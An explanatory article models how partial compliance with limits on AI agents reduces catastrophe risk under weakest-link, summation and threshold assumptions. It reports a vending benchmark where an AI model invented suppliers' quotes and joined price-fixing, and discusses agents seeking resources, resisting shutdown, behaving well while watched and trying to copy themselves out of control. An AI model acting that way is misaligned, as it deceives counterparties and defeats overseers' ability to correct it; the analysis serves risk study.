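# Weakest-link risk and how many deployers must comply with limits on AI agents

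## What do weakest-link, summation and best-shot mean?

Weakest-link, summation and best-shot are terms from the economic theory of public goods. They describe three ways in which the efforts of many people, firms or countries combine into something they all share. The way efforts combine determines how much everyone gets when some parties do their part and others don't. The same is true of efforts to limit AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. If most of the companies and states that run such agents agree to keep them within limits and a few refuse, the agreement may provide most of the safety it aimed at or almost none, depending on which of the three applies.

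A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from benefiting. A stable climate has both properties. Ocean fish are non-excludable but rival, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A satellite network is non-rival but excludable, because its owner can shut people out. Public goods invite free-riding because people benefit whether or not they pay. A government can solve this within its own country by taxing everyone and supplying the good, but no such authority exists between countries.

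The standard theory treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other rules, and Arce and Sandler (2001) build on this extension in *Transnational public goods*. Each rule is an aggregation function, which turns the parties' contributions into the amount of the good that everyone gets. Here x_i is the contribution of party i and X is the resulting amount. The table applies each rule to three parties who contribute 2, 5 and 9 units.

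| Rule | Formula | X for 2, 5 and 9 | X if the smallest contributor adds 1 | X if the largest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | X = min(x_i) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Summation | X = sum of x_i | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Best-shot | X = max(x_i) | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Brooks retells Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each resident builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. When the sea rises, it comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so building any dike higher than the lowest one is wasted work.

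Greenhouse gas emissions follow the summation rule, because the atmosphere responds to the world total. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, writes in an essay for Resources that each country therefore has an incentive to let the others act. He adds that if only a few countries cut back, carbon-intensive industry will probably move to the rest, which economists call leakage. But Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book on global public goods, observes that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference, so climate policy can succeed without them. Under the weakest-link rule, as on the island's coast, it would fail without them.

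The usual example of a best-shot problem is an asteroid on course for the Earth. One successful deflection saves everyone, so a second adds nothing. Barrett expects that a single country would find it worth paying for the whole mission, without international cooperation.

Brooks tells the island story in order to attack it. A cautious islander can build a dike around his own plot, including the inland border, and stay dry whatever his neighbour does. On a square island split between two owners, that takes three side-lengths of wall instead of two, so it costs 50% more for the same height. More generally, a risk has a weakest-link structure only while careful parties can't protect themselves from careless ones at a tolerable cost.

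### Between the extremes

Arce and Sandler doubt that the strict minimum and the strict maximum are common in real cross-border problems, and they work with softer versions. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution matters most, but larger ones still count. In their numerical example, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. If one contributes a single unit and the other nothing, each gets a benefit of 2 before costs, whereas under a strict minimum they would get nothing. Another unit raises the benefit to 4 if it comes from the country that gave nothing, but only to 3 if it comes from the country that gave one. One of their examples is protection against computer viruses on a shared network, because a careless user endangers the rest but careful users still gain from their own precautions. In a better-shot good, the largest contribution matters most, but smaller ones still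 count. From the same starting contributions, another unit raises the benefit from 4 to 7 if it comes from the country that gave one, and to 6 if it comes from the country that gave nothing.

In a threshold structure, contributions have little effect until their total passes a critical level, and then they have a large one. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a set of slides for the United Nations, gives the example of an early-warning system for disasters such as tsunamis. A half-built system would not warn anyone. Sandler also lists a weighted sum, X = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n, for cases where some parties' contributions count for more than others'. Such weights are hard to avoid with AI, because compliance by a company that runs a million agents counts for more than compliance by a hobbyist who runs one.

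### Varian on the reliability of systems

The closest precedent for applying these rules to safety comes from computing. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian asks how reliable a system will be when it depends on several people's effort. He gives the example of a city under attack, whose defence may depend on the combined work of everyone building a single wall, on the lowest stretch of an uneven wall, or on the highest of several walls. According to *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability* (2022), a software project can contain all three cases at once. The program's correctness can depend on the developer who introduces bugs, the search for vulnerabilities can depend on the testers' total effort, and the architecture can depend on the best contributor.

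Varian writes F for the aggregation function and P(F) for the probability that the system works. Agent i (here a person, not a program) values a working system at v_i and pays c_i for each unit of effort, so he chooses his effort x_i to maximize

P(F(x_1, …, x_n)) · v_i − c_i · x_i.

Each extra unit of effort raises P by less than the one before, so the agent adds effort until the next unit is no longer worth its cost. Under summation, the agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work while the rest free-ride. Under weakest-link, the agent with the lowest ratio limits everyone's effort, because nobody gains by putting in more than he does.

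Agents who find effort more burdensome take less care. If agents differ in this respect, a larger group will tend to include both a more diligent member and a more careless one than a smaller group would. Varian concludes that adding agents therefore makes a system more reliable under summation and less reliable under weakest-link. This result depends on the agents being different. If identical agents each choose their own effort, the system is equally reliable however many there are.

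The two cases also call for different legal rules. Under summation, Varian shows, a court can get the right amount of effort by fining the party who can reduce the risk most cheaply for the losses that a failure imposes on the others. With a weakest link, every party has to take care, and making parties pay for damage regardless of how careful they were does not in general achieve this. A negligence rule does, because the court sets a standard of due care and charges only those who fall below it. A limit on AI agents that applied to everyone who runs one would closely resemble such a standard. However, the people in this part of Varian's model all want the system to work and skimp only because effort is costly, which describes a hurried company much better than a saboteur.

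### From care to harm

These formulas describe a good, whereas most discussion of AI risk is about harm, and translating one into the other flips the labels. Let each party's danger be h_i = K − x_i, where x_i is the care it takes and K is the danger it would pose if it took none. Then

max(h_i) = K − min(x_i).

When safety depends on the least careful party, harm depends on the most dangerous one, so a weakest-link problem in safety is a best-shot problem in destruction. The two are easy to mix up when one writer counts precautions and another counts attacks. A summation problem has the same name either way, because if care adds up, so does harm.

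Each party to an agreement limiting AI agents would contribute by deploying limited-ambition agents instead of maximizing ones. A maximizing agent is set to push an open-ended goal as far as it can. If a shop owner tells an agent only to raise profit, for example, it never reaches a point where it has done enough, because another pound of profit always counts as an improvement. A limited-ambition agent has bounds on its goals, resources or scope of action, and it stops when the task is adequately done. The shop owner could instead ask for a 10% rise by the end of the quarter, set a budget of £2,000, allow the agent only to change prices and order stock, and have it stop when it reaches the target.

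The owner is a deployer, as is any company, state or group that runs an AI agent and decides what it pursues. A restraint norm is a voluntary or binding rule that deployers run only limited-ambition agents. A defector is a deployer that runs a maximizing agent despite the norm, and the compliance rate is the share of capable deployers that follow the norm.

Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, has simulated something close to the unbounded shop. Agents run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and their score is the money in the account at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A higher balance is always better, so the goal has no upper limit even though the time is limited. In one version, agents were told to do "whatever it takes" to maximize that balance, according to BusinessDay's *Claude Opus 4.6 outperforms peers in business simulation*. Claude Opus 4.6,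 a model from the AI company Anthropic, made $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, then broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar schemes.

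Anthropic and Andon Labs gave somewhat tighter instructions to the agent that ran a real shop in Anthropic's office. The prompt, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the agent to generate profits, but it also said that the inventory held about 30 of each product and warned against ordering far more than that. This limits the stock but leaves the profit goal open, so the office shop falls somewhere between the two kinds of agent. The models and settings differ, so the contrast is not an experiment on limits. But the examples show that instructions and permissions can differ a good deal even when the job, running a small shop, is the same.

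### Which rule does AI safety follow?

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* includes a category, "mutual restraint", that seems to fit a restraint norm closely. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his full classification, which also includes single best effort, weakest link and aggregate effort (his terms for best-shot, weakest-link and summation) and "coordination". Coordination covers cases where countries all need to do the same thing, such as adopting common standards for oil tankers. Mutual restraint covers cases where they need to refrain from something, such as testing or using nuclear weapons. Barrett considers mutual restraint hard to enforce and lists treaties, norms and customary law as ways to supply it.

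But "mutual restraint" only describes what each party contributes, not how the contributions combine. A fishing fleet that breaks its quota takes some extra fish, while quotas still prevent most overfishing. A country that breaks the taboo on nuclear weapons may start a war that undoes everyone else's restraint. Both cases are failures of restraint, but they have different aggregation functions.

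AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to a superintelligent AI built by governments and put different parts of the problem in different categories. It classed solving the technical problem of control as a single best effort, and stopping any country from capturing the benefits for itself as mutual restraint. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), which summarizes a literature review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, likewise leaves open whether the solution to each AI problem depends mainly on one actor's effort or needs something from many actors.

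The most explicit mapping is the one by Blomquist and colleagues, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners published in March 2025. They use all three of Hirshleifer's rules:

- Shared standards for assessing safety go under aggregate effort. The comparison is with the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries.
- Basic safety capabilities and monitoring go under weakest link, since Blomquist and colleagues hold that unsafe development in any location could create risks for all. They compare this with disease surveillance.
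- Research breakthroughs go under single best shot, for example in formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). Once somebody makes the discovery, others can adopt it.

These assignments are suggestions, each made in a short paragraph and hedged with "could" and "might", and some are open to dispute. Barrett's table puts technical standards under coordination, where the difficulty is agreeing on a standard, which becomes self-enforcing once enough countries have joined. One could also argue that a single well-made safety test that everyone else copies is closer to a best shot. The weakest-link entry matters most for a restraint norm, and there Blomquist and colleagues assume the disputed point, that one unsafe project anywhere endangers everybody. The exercise does establish that "AI safety" is too broad to have one aggregation function, since better proofs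 can come from a single laboratory while monitoring has to reach every country.

How much partial compliance with a restraint norm helps depends heavily on which rule applies. Imagine 100 deployers of equal capability, of which 95 comply. If harms add up, and the restrained activity does not shift to the five defectors, the norm removes 95% of the harm. With 50 complying it would remove half, and each additional deployer that complies reduces harm by the same amount. If a single maximizing agent is enough to cause a catastrophe, the five defectors still put everyone at risk. The size of that risk depends on the per-defector risk, p, which is the chance that one defector's agent causes a catastrophe within a stated period. When p is high, five defectors can be nearly as bad as a hundred. The claim to be tested is therefore that enforcement has to be close to perfect if one dangerous agent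 suffices, whereas partial enforcement brings proportional gains if harm is additive.

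## How does the risk fall as more deployers comply?

Suppose that k deployers defect from a restraint norm and that each defector's agent has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe within a year. Compliant deployers add no risk, and the defectors' agents fail independently, so what happens with one has no bearing on the others. One defector gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. Two defectors both get through it with probability (1 − p)^2, and all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

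P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table shows this chance, rounded, for 100 capable deployers at compliance rates of 0%, 50%, 90% and 99%, meaning that 100, 50, 10 or 1 of them defect.

| Per-defector risk p | 100 defectors | 50 defectors | 10 defectors | 1 defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.5% | 65% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 39% | 9.6% | 1% |
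| 0.001 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

In the top row a single defector makes a catastrophe certain. This is the strict weakest-link case, where a compliance rate of 99% gives no more safety than 0%. The bottom row is close to summation, since halving the number of defectors almost halves the risk and cutting it to ten removes about nine tenths. Multiplying out the formula shows why:

1 − (1 − p)^k = kp − [k(k − 1)/2]p^2 + …

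When kp is small, the terms after the first hardly matter and the risk is close to kp. With a hundred defectors at p = 0.001, kp is 10%, while the exact risk is 9.5%. The product is slightly high because it counts a year with two catastrophes twice. With the same hundred defectors at p = 0.1, kp would be 1,000%, which is too high to be a probability.

In every row of this table, a single agent can cause the catastrophe. Yet when 90 of 100 deployers comply, the risk falls by about nine tenths at p = 0.001 and by only a tenth of a percentage point at p = 0.5. Partial compliance can therefore greatly reduce the risk even when one agent is enough to cause the catastrophe, but it is nearly useless if kp is still high for the remaining defectors. As a rough guide, the summation formula is within about 5% of the true risk while kp stays below 0.1, and the risk is above 95% once kp passes 3. With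 five defectors among 100 deployers, as in the earlier example, the risk is 97% at p = 0.5, 41% at p = 0.1 and 0.5% at p = 0.001.

In Varian's weakest-link model, the whole system has one chance of failing, which depends on the least effort that anyone makes, so adding identical agents doesn't change its reliability. Here each defector adds a separate chance of failure, so a hundred equally careful defectors are more dangerous than ten.

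Economists have another way of moving gradually from one aggregation function to the next. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, use a family of functions whose simplest form is

X = (x_1^r + … + x_n^r)^(1/r).

With r = 1, X is the sum of the contributions. As r falls toward minus infinity, X approaches the smallest contribution, and as r rises toward infinity, X approaches the largest. For contributions of 2, 5 and 9, setting r = 2 gives 10.5, which lies between the maximum of 9 and the sum of 16. The exponent can describe many intermediate cases, but it is hard to know what evidence would settle its value for AI agents. Tests and accident records could at least provide evidence about the per-defector risk.

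### The last defectors matter most

Subtracting the risk with k − 1 defectors from the risk with k gives what the marginal defector adds:

P(k) − P(k − 1) = p(1 − p)^(k − 1).

Each additional defector raises the risk by the chance that its agent causes a catastrophe and none of the others does. At p = 0.1, the hundredth defector adds 0.0003 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.9 and a sole defector adds 10. Persuading the first 50 of 100 defectors to comply therefore lowers the risk by only half a point, while persuading the last ten lowers it by 65 points. At p = 0.001, each defector adds about the same risk, from 0.09 points for the hundredth to 0.1 for the last one remaining.

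With a high p, a campaign for a restraint norm would look like a failure for most of its course, even though each early convert multiplies the chance of getting through the year by the same factor as a later one. That factor is 1/(1 − p), an 11% increase at p = 0.1. Going from 100 defectors to 50 raises the chance about 190-fold, but only from 0.003% to 0.5%. The early conversions are therefore worthwhile if the later ones follow, but achieve little if the campaign stalls halfway.

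### How many defectors can a risk ceiling allow?

A government might instead start from the most risk it will accept, R, and ask how many defectors that leaves room for. It needs 1 − (1 − p)^k to be at most R. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

k ≤ ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − p),

rounded down to a whole number. (The inequality changes direction on the way because ln(1 − p) is negative.)

| Per-defector risk p | Defectors allowed at R = 1% | At R = 10% | At R = 50% |
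|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 105 | 692 |

Compliance has to be complete exactly when p is greater than R, so two people can agree about the technology and still disagree about whether a single defector is tolerable. If both put p at 0.05, the one who accepts a yearly risk of 10% can tolerate two defectors, while the one who accepts 1% can tolerate none.

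The ceiling limits the number of defectors, regardless of how many deployers there are. If ten defectors are allowed, the required compliance rate is 90% among 100 capable deployers and 99.9% among 10,000. Lowering p allows more defectors. At R = 1%, halving p from 0.001 to 0.0005 doubles the limit from ten to twenty.

### From one year to many

Over y years the exponent becomes ky, so for a given p the total risk depends only on the number of defectors multiplied by the number of years. At p = 0.1 a year, ten defectors create the same 65% risk in one year as one defector does in ten. If a norm cuts the number of defectors to a tenth, the total risk takes ten times as long to reach the same level.

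The average wait for a catastrophe is 1/P(k) years, counting the year in which it happens. At p = 0.1, cutting ten defectors to five lengthens the wait from about 1.5 years to about 2.4. At p = 0.001, cutting 100 defectors to 50 lengthens it from 10.5 years to 20.5. The wait falls short of doubling in the first case only because the calculation counts in whole years, so no wait can be shorter than one. If a catastrophe can happen at any moment, with the same yearly risk, halving the number of defectors exactly doubles the average wait, and cutting ten to five at p = 0.1 lengthens it from 0.95 years to 1.9. Partial compliance therefore delays a catastrophe on average even when p is high, although here only by about a year.

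When the yearly risk of an accident is small and constant, an accident is more likely than not to happen before the average wait is over. The virologist Ron Fouchier calculated that the chance of an infection escaping from his laboratory was one in a million per year, and he expressed this as a wait of a million years. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, used the same numbers to calculate a 63% chance of at least one escape within that time. The same 63% applies to any small yearly risk p over a period of 1/p years. The chance of at least one accident in the first tenth of that period is about 9.5%.

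### Earlier uses of the formula

Laboratory accidents are the closest thing to a tested application, because p can be estimated from records. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) started from a US Centers for Disease Control report of four undetected or unreported infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, this gives an 18% chance of at least one escape. With a worst-case p of 2.4%, derived from a government assessment of a planned facility in Kansas, the chance is 91%. Klotz and Sylvester multiplied that 91% by a 30% chance that an escaped infection starts a pandemic, which gave a 27% chance of a pandemic.

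That second multiplication matters for AI as well, since a catastrophe need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that, if one happens, humanity avoids extinction or another permanent end. It also has a separate term for permanent losses that involve no such catastrophe, such as people gradually losing control over their future. The formula for k defectors leaves out such losses.

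In the 2015 letter, Klotz compared three values of p, the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory, for 30 laboratories over ten years. The chance of at least one escape was 45% with the 0.2% from government records, 5.8% with a tenth of that, and 0.03% with Fouchier's figure. Closing half the laboratories would roughly halve the risk at the two lower values, and would cut it from 45% to 26% at the highest. Klotz and Fouchier disagreed about p far more than about the arithmetic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, quotes one estimate of a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year, and Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic every 33 billion years. These estimates differ by more than a millionfold, even though the field has decades of accident records. Undark reports that Klotz now describes as out of date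 a 2012 estimate that gave perhaps even odds of an escape within five and a half years.

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) applies the same reasoning to people instead of laboratories. Torres imagines a future Earth with 10 billion inhabitants, of whom only 500 have access to a "doomsday button". If, in a given decade, each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident, there is a 99% chance that somebody does. With 250 people the chance would still be 92%, and getting it down to 10% would mean leaving no more than ten people with access. The example assumes that everyone with access is equally likely to press the button by accident, that their accidents are independent, and that pressing it always works. An AI agent that went wrong might fail to do lasting damage, so p has to be the chance that an agent both goes wrong and causes such damage.

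Torres also compares two worlds to argue that the risk depends on more than access. In one, nearly everybody can get hold of many world-destroying weapons, but the inhabitants are peaceful. In the other, there is only one weapon, but the quarter of the inhabitants who can use it are psychopaths. The peaceful world is safer despite its much larger k, because its p is so low. Few real people would want to use such a weapon, since most terrorists and states have aims that depend on humanity surviving. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, therefore expects that far more people could cause such a disaster by accident than would cause it on purpose. For a restraint norm, this suggests that k should include careless deployers as well as malicious ones.

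John Sotos applied the arithmetic to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see so little sign of alien civilizations. An earlier paper, *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), had argued that every civilization able to travel in space soon destroys itself, when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. The formula also implies eventual destruction for any fixed p above zero, because the risk approaches 100% as people or years accumulate. Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019) models a civilization's lifetime using the number of people who have the necessary technology, N, and the yearly chance that each of them uses it to end civilization, P. The expected lifetime is less than 1/(NP). If 10,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year, half of all such civilizations would be gone within about 69 years.

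Sotos estimated the technological parameter from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and arrived at a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilization. He calculated that after 80 median lifetimes only one civilization in 10^24 would be left. That figure is one half raised to the 80th power, so it holds only if the yearly risk never changes. It would not apply to a civilization that learned to restrict access or to stop outbreaks.

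*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the model to AI by treating a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, as one more entity that could end civilization. This raises N by one, which shortens the median lifetime by about two and a half days in the example above with 10,000 people. Less capable software that gave many people the ability to make a plague would raise N much more and is the greater danger, according to the paper. The paper also includes a limit that follows from the formula for the marginal defector: the risk a superintelligence adds can't exceed the chance that civilization would otherwise survive the risk from humans.

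The comparison depends on giving the superintelligence the same P, or yearly probability of ending civilization, as one human. The paper cites a 2008 estimate by scholars of existential risk of a 5% chance that a superintelligent machine would kill a billion people before 2100. Spread evenly over 92 years, this is about 0.056% a year. Killing a billion people is not the same as ending civilization, but an entity with that yearly risk would add as much risk as about 560 people at one in a million each.

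### Defectors who differ

When defectors have different risks, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k).

Suppose ten deployers have a p of 0.1 and ninety have a p of 0.001. If nobody complies, the risk is 68%. If only the ninety safer ones comply, the compliance rate is 90% and the risk is still 65%. If only the ten dangerous ones comply, the compliance rate is 10% and the risk is 8.6%. The compliance rate will therefore overstate the norm's effect if the most reckless deployers are also the most likely to refuse, which seems plausible. It will understate the effect if most of the danger lies with a few large companies that regulators can reach.

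This is also an objection to the doomsday button. The forum post *who shapes global risk* points out that its author's neighbours have no influence over whether Pakistan and India fight a nuclear war, since usually very few groups have the power to cause such events. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, accepts part of this criticism and proposes combining the study of dangerous individuals with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which starts by asking who would be most responsible for a global catastrophe.

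*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses unequal risks for people who might misuse AI. Its model multiplies the number of people who could engineer a virus, about 89,000, by the chance that they try in a given year and by the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. This adds up the individual risks, which is accurate enough here because the total is only about 0.15% a year. If AI systems could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody took countermeasures, the estimate would rise to 981,000 people and the yearly risk to 1.05%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to almost 13%.

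So the number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers have less training and Righetti considers them less likely to try. In the starting estimate, somebody with a doctorate in laboratory biology is about ten times as likely to make an attempt as somebody with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Multiplying the new number of people by the old average risk per person would overstate the total risk by more than half.

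### Defectors who fail together

The assumption that agents fail independently is probably the least realistic one. In the next table, each agent still has a 10% chance of failing, and only the relationship between failures, or the number needed to cause a catastrophe, changes.

| Assumption | 100 defectors | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100% | 99.5% | 65% | 41% | 10% |
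| One shared model, so all fail or none does | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Even odds that p is 0 or 0.2 for everyone | 50% | 50% | 45% | 34% | 10% |
| The first failed attempt stops everyone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 10% |
| Three failures needed in the same year | 99.8% | 89% | 7.0% | 0.9% | 0% |

Deployers often build their agents on the same base model, a general-purpose AI model that one company trains and many others adapt. If a flaw in that model shows up in every agent or in none, a hundred defectors are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, so getting 99 of them to comply doesn't reduce the risk. The risk stays at 10% until the last defector complies, which gives the curve the strict weakest-link shape even though p is low.

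If the hundred defectors used four models that failed independently of one another, the risk would be 34%. It would fall to 27% if every deployer using one of those models switched to another of the four or stopped, however many deployers that involved. In that situation it makes more sense to count models than deployers, and to aim enforcement at the companies that supply the models. Agents with the same base model can still have different instructions and permissions, so most real cases probably lie between the first two rows.

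Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose there are even odds that maximizing agents are harmless and that each carries a risk of 0.2. The average is 0.1, which the formula turns into a total risk of 65% for ten defectors, but the correct figure is 45%. The total can never exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the agents are harmless. Cutting 100 defectors to ten therefore lowers the risk by only five points. If we are unsure whether such agents can cause a catastrophe at all, using the average p in the simple formula overstates both the total risk and the benefit from the first 90 deployers to comply.

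Mistakes about dependence can distort p itself. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the risk of a release from the Kansas facility at about 70% over 50 years, and later cut it to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies", as Klotz and Sylvester recount. If safeguards tend to fail together, whether in a laboratory or around an AI agent, multiplying their separate failure rates makes an accident look much less likely than it is.

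A different kind of dependence arises when people learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify the claim that an AI system is safe, gives the formula for n AI subsystems and calls it a naive model. One reason is that developers who saw a system try and fail to, for example, copy itself out of their control would probably scrutinize all similar systems more closely. In the paper's deliberately extreme example, they withdraw every system until they have reapproved the case for its safety.

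To see how much this could help, let a be the chance that an agent makes a serious attempt and s the chance that an attempt succeeds, so that p = as. If attempts come one at a time and the first failure stops everyone, there is never a second attempt. The total risk is

s[1 − (1 − a)^k],

which can't exceed s however many defectors there are. The table uses a = 0.5 and s = 0.2. A hundred defectors then carry a risk of 20% instead of nearly 100%. But *Safety Cases* has in mind developers who can withdraw their own systems. Defectors have already refused one rule, so somebody would have to notice the failed attempt and then persuade or force all of them to stop. A quick sequence of attempts, or one that nobody noticed, would bring the risk back toward the first row.

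### Thresholds and changing risks

In a threshold structure a single failure is survivable. Imagine that a country's emergency services can cope with two serious AI failures in a year but not with three. The risk is then the chance that at least three of k agents fail, which comes from the binomial distribution:

1 − [(1 − p)^k + kp(1 − p)^(k − 1) + (k(k − 1)/2)p^2(1 − p)^(k − 2)].

Partial compliance reduces the risk much more here. Cutting the number of defectors from ten to five lowers the risk from 7.0% to 0.9%, and with two defectors there is no risk. Getting the first 50 of 100 deployers to comply still achieves fairly little. Enforcement has to bring the number of defectors down to around the threshold, but not to zero.

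In practice, nobody is likely to know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be any number of defectors from 1 to 100, and a catastrophe happens as soon as that number is reached, then k defectors carry a risk of k%. Each defector who starts complying lowers the risk by one percentage point, so even with a sharp threshold, the risk falls in a straight line, as it does under summation.

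These calculations hold p fixed as k changes, which may also be wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that racing makes states and companies less careful, and that the spread of AI to more actors makes a coordinated pause harder. If having fewer defectors reduced racing, each one could become safer. If p fell from 0.1 to 0.06 as the number of defectors fell from ten to five, the risk would drop from 65% to 27%. With p still at 0.1, it would drop only to 41%.

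Leakage can offset the benefit of compliance. If the five deployers who comply lose their customers to the five who don't, each defector may end up running two maximizing agents instead of one. With a risk of 0.1 for each agent, a defector's p rises to 0.19. The overall risk is then still 65%, even though the number of defectors has halved.

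## Could a single maximizing agent cause a catastrophe?

The benefit of partial compliance depends heavily on the per-defector risk, p. Unlike laboratory escapes, AI catastrophes have no accident records from which to estimate p, so the estimate has to rest on an argument about how such a catastrophe would happen and on evidence about each step.

The argument that one agent could cause it has four premises:

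1. An open-ended goal favours gaining resources and resisting shutdown.
2. The agent is capable enough to succeed at both.
3. Nobody stops it in time.
4. Nobody can reverse the result.

### How the argument works

If the shop owner tells an agent only to raise profit, the agent has a reason to seek money, computing power and control over suppliers, because these usually increase profit whatever the shop sells. It also has a reason to stay switched on. If the agent earns £10,000 a year and the owner has a 10% chance of shutting it down each year, it will run for ten years on average and earn £100,000. Halving that chance would double both figures, so an agent that counted only profit would pay up to £100,000 to halve it, even if it had no fear of death or dislike of its owner. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls resources and survival instrumental goals, because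 they help with almost any final goal.

Limiting an agent's goal may not be enough. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can't be certain that it counted correctly, however often it recounts, so if it maximizes its chance of having succeeded, it could keep acquiring equipment to check. A limited-ambition agent therefore also needs a level of confidence at which it stops.

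The first premise is about which actions a goal favours, but an agent might not take them. A weak agent may not work out that shutdown matters, and developers may have trained a stronger one never to deceive its owner, even for profit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't expect such training to work reliably. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well, and they argue that this process gives developers little control over the model's goals. If they are right, a deployer could follow the restraint norm by giving the agent a modest task and still be running a maximizing agent. Real compliance would then require not building such a system at all.

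Yudkowsky and Soares have a superintelligence in mind for the second premise. They don't claim to know how it would win. A beginner who plays the best chess program can't say which move will beat him, but he can be confident of losing. The comparison is weaker when applied outside chess, because an agent may need factories, experiments or human helpers, which take time and which people may notice.

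The third premise is more plausible if the agent can plan ahead. As long as people can still shut it down, an agent with harmful goals does best by behaving well, so its developers may see no failed attempt to learn from. The earlier calculation, which assumed that the first failure stops everyone, would then be too optimistic, because the first attempt anyone sees might succeed. On the fourth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI with a space probe, which engineers can't repair after launch. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but they can't do that if they don't survive the first one.

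The per-defector risk is the product of the four chances, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The next table gives all four the same value and shows how many defectors a government could then tolerate, using the formula from the last section.

| Chance of each step | p | Defectors allowed at a 1% risk ceiling | At a 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0 | 1 |
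| 0.2 | 0.16% | 6 | 65 |

As the probability assigned to each premise rises from fairly low to very high, the result moves from near summation to near the strict weakest-link case. Multiplying separate estimates for each step will make p too low if the estimates ignore the dependence between steps. An agent capable enough to seize resources is probably harder to stop than an average one, so the third step should be more likely once the second has happened.

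Even a high p doesn't quite establish that the problem has a weakest-link structure. The usual argument is that the group that cares least about safety decides everyone's fate, because a harmful superintelligence has to appear only once and can then shut down every competing project. But if the first superintelligence can shut down its competitors, a safe one could stop the careless projects too. The least careful project would then decide the outcome only if it finished first. Carelessness may well save time, though, which would make that project likely to finish first.

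### Bostrom's types of vulnerability

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) generalizes the worry about single actors. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilization that invents it, and so far nobody has drawn one. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Such devastation is not necessarily permanent, so his threshold is lower than the one in the fourth premise. He distinguishes four ways a technology could make a civilization vulnerable.

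| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example | Actors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its inventors set it off by accident | A physics experiment with an unforeseen, fatal side effect | One |
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and so easy to make that a few people who want mass destruction are enough | Nuclear bombs that anyone could build at home | One or a few |
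| 2a | Powerful states are able to cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that would succeed without retaliation | A few |
| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours | Very many |

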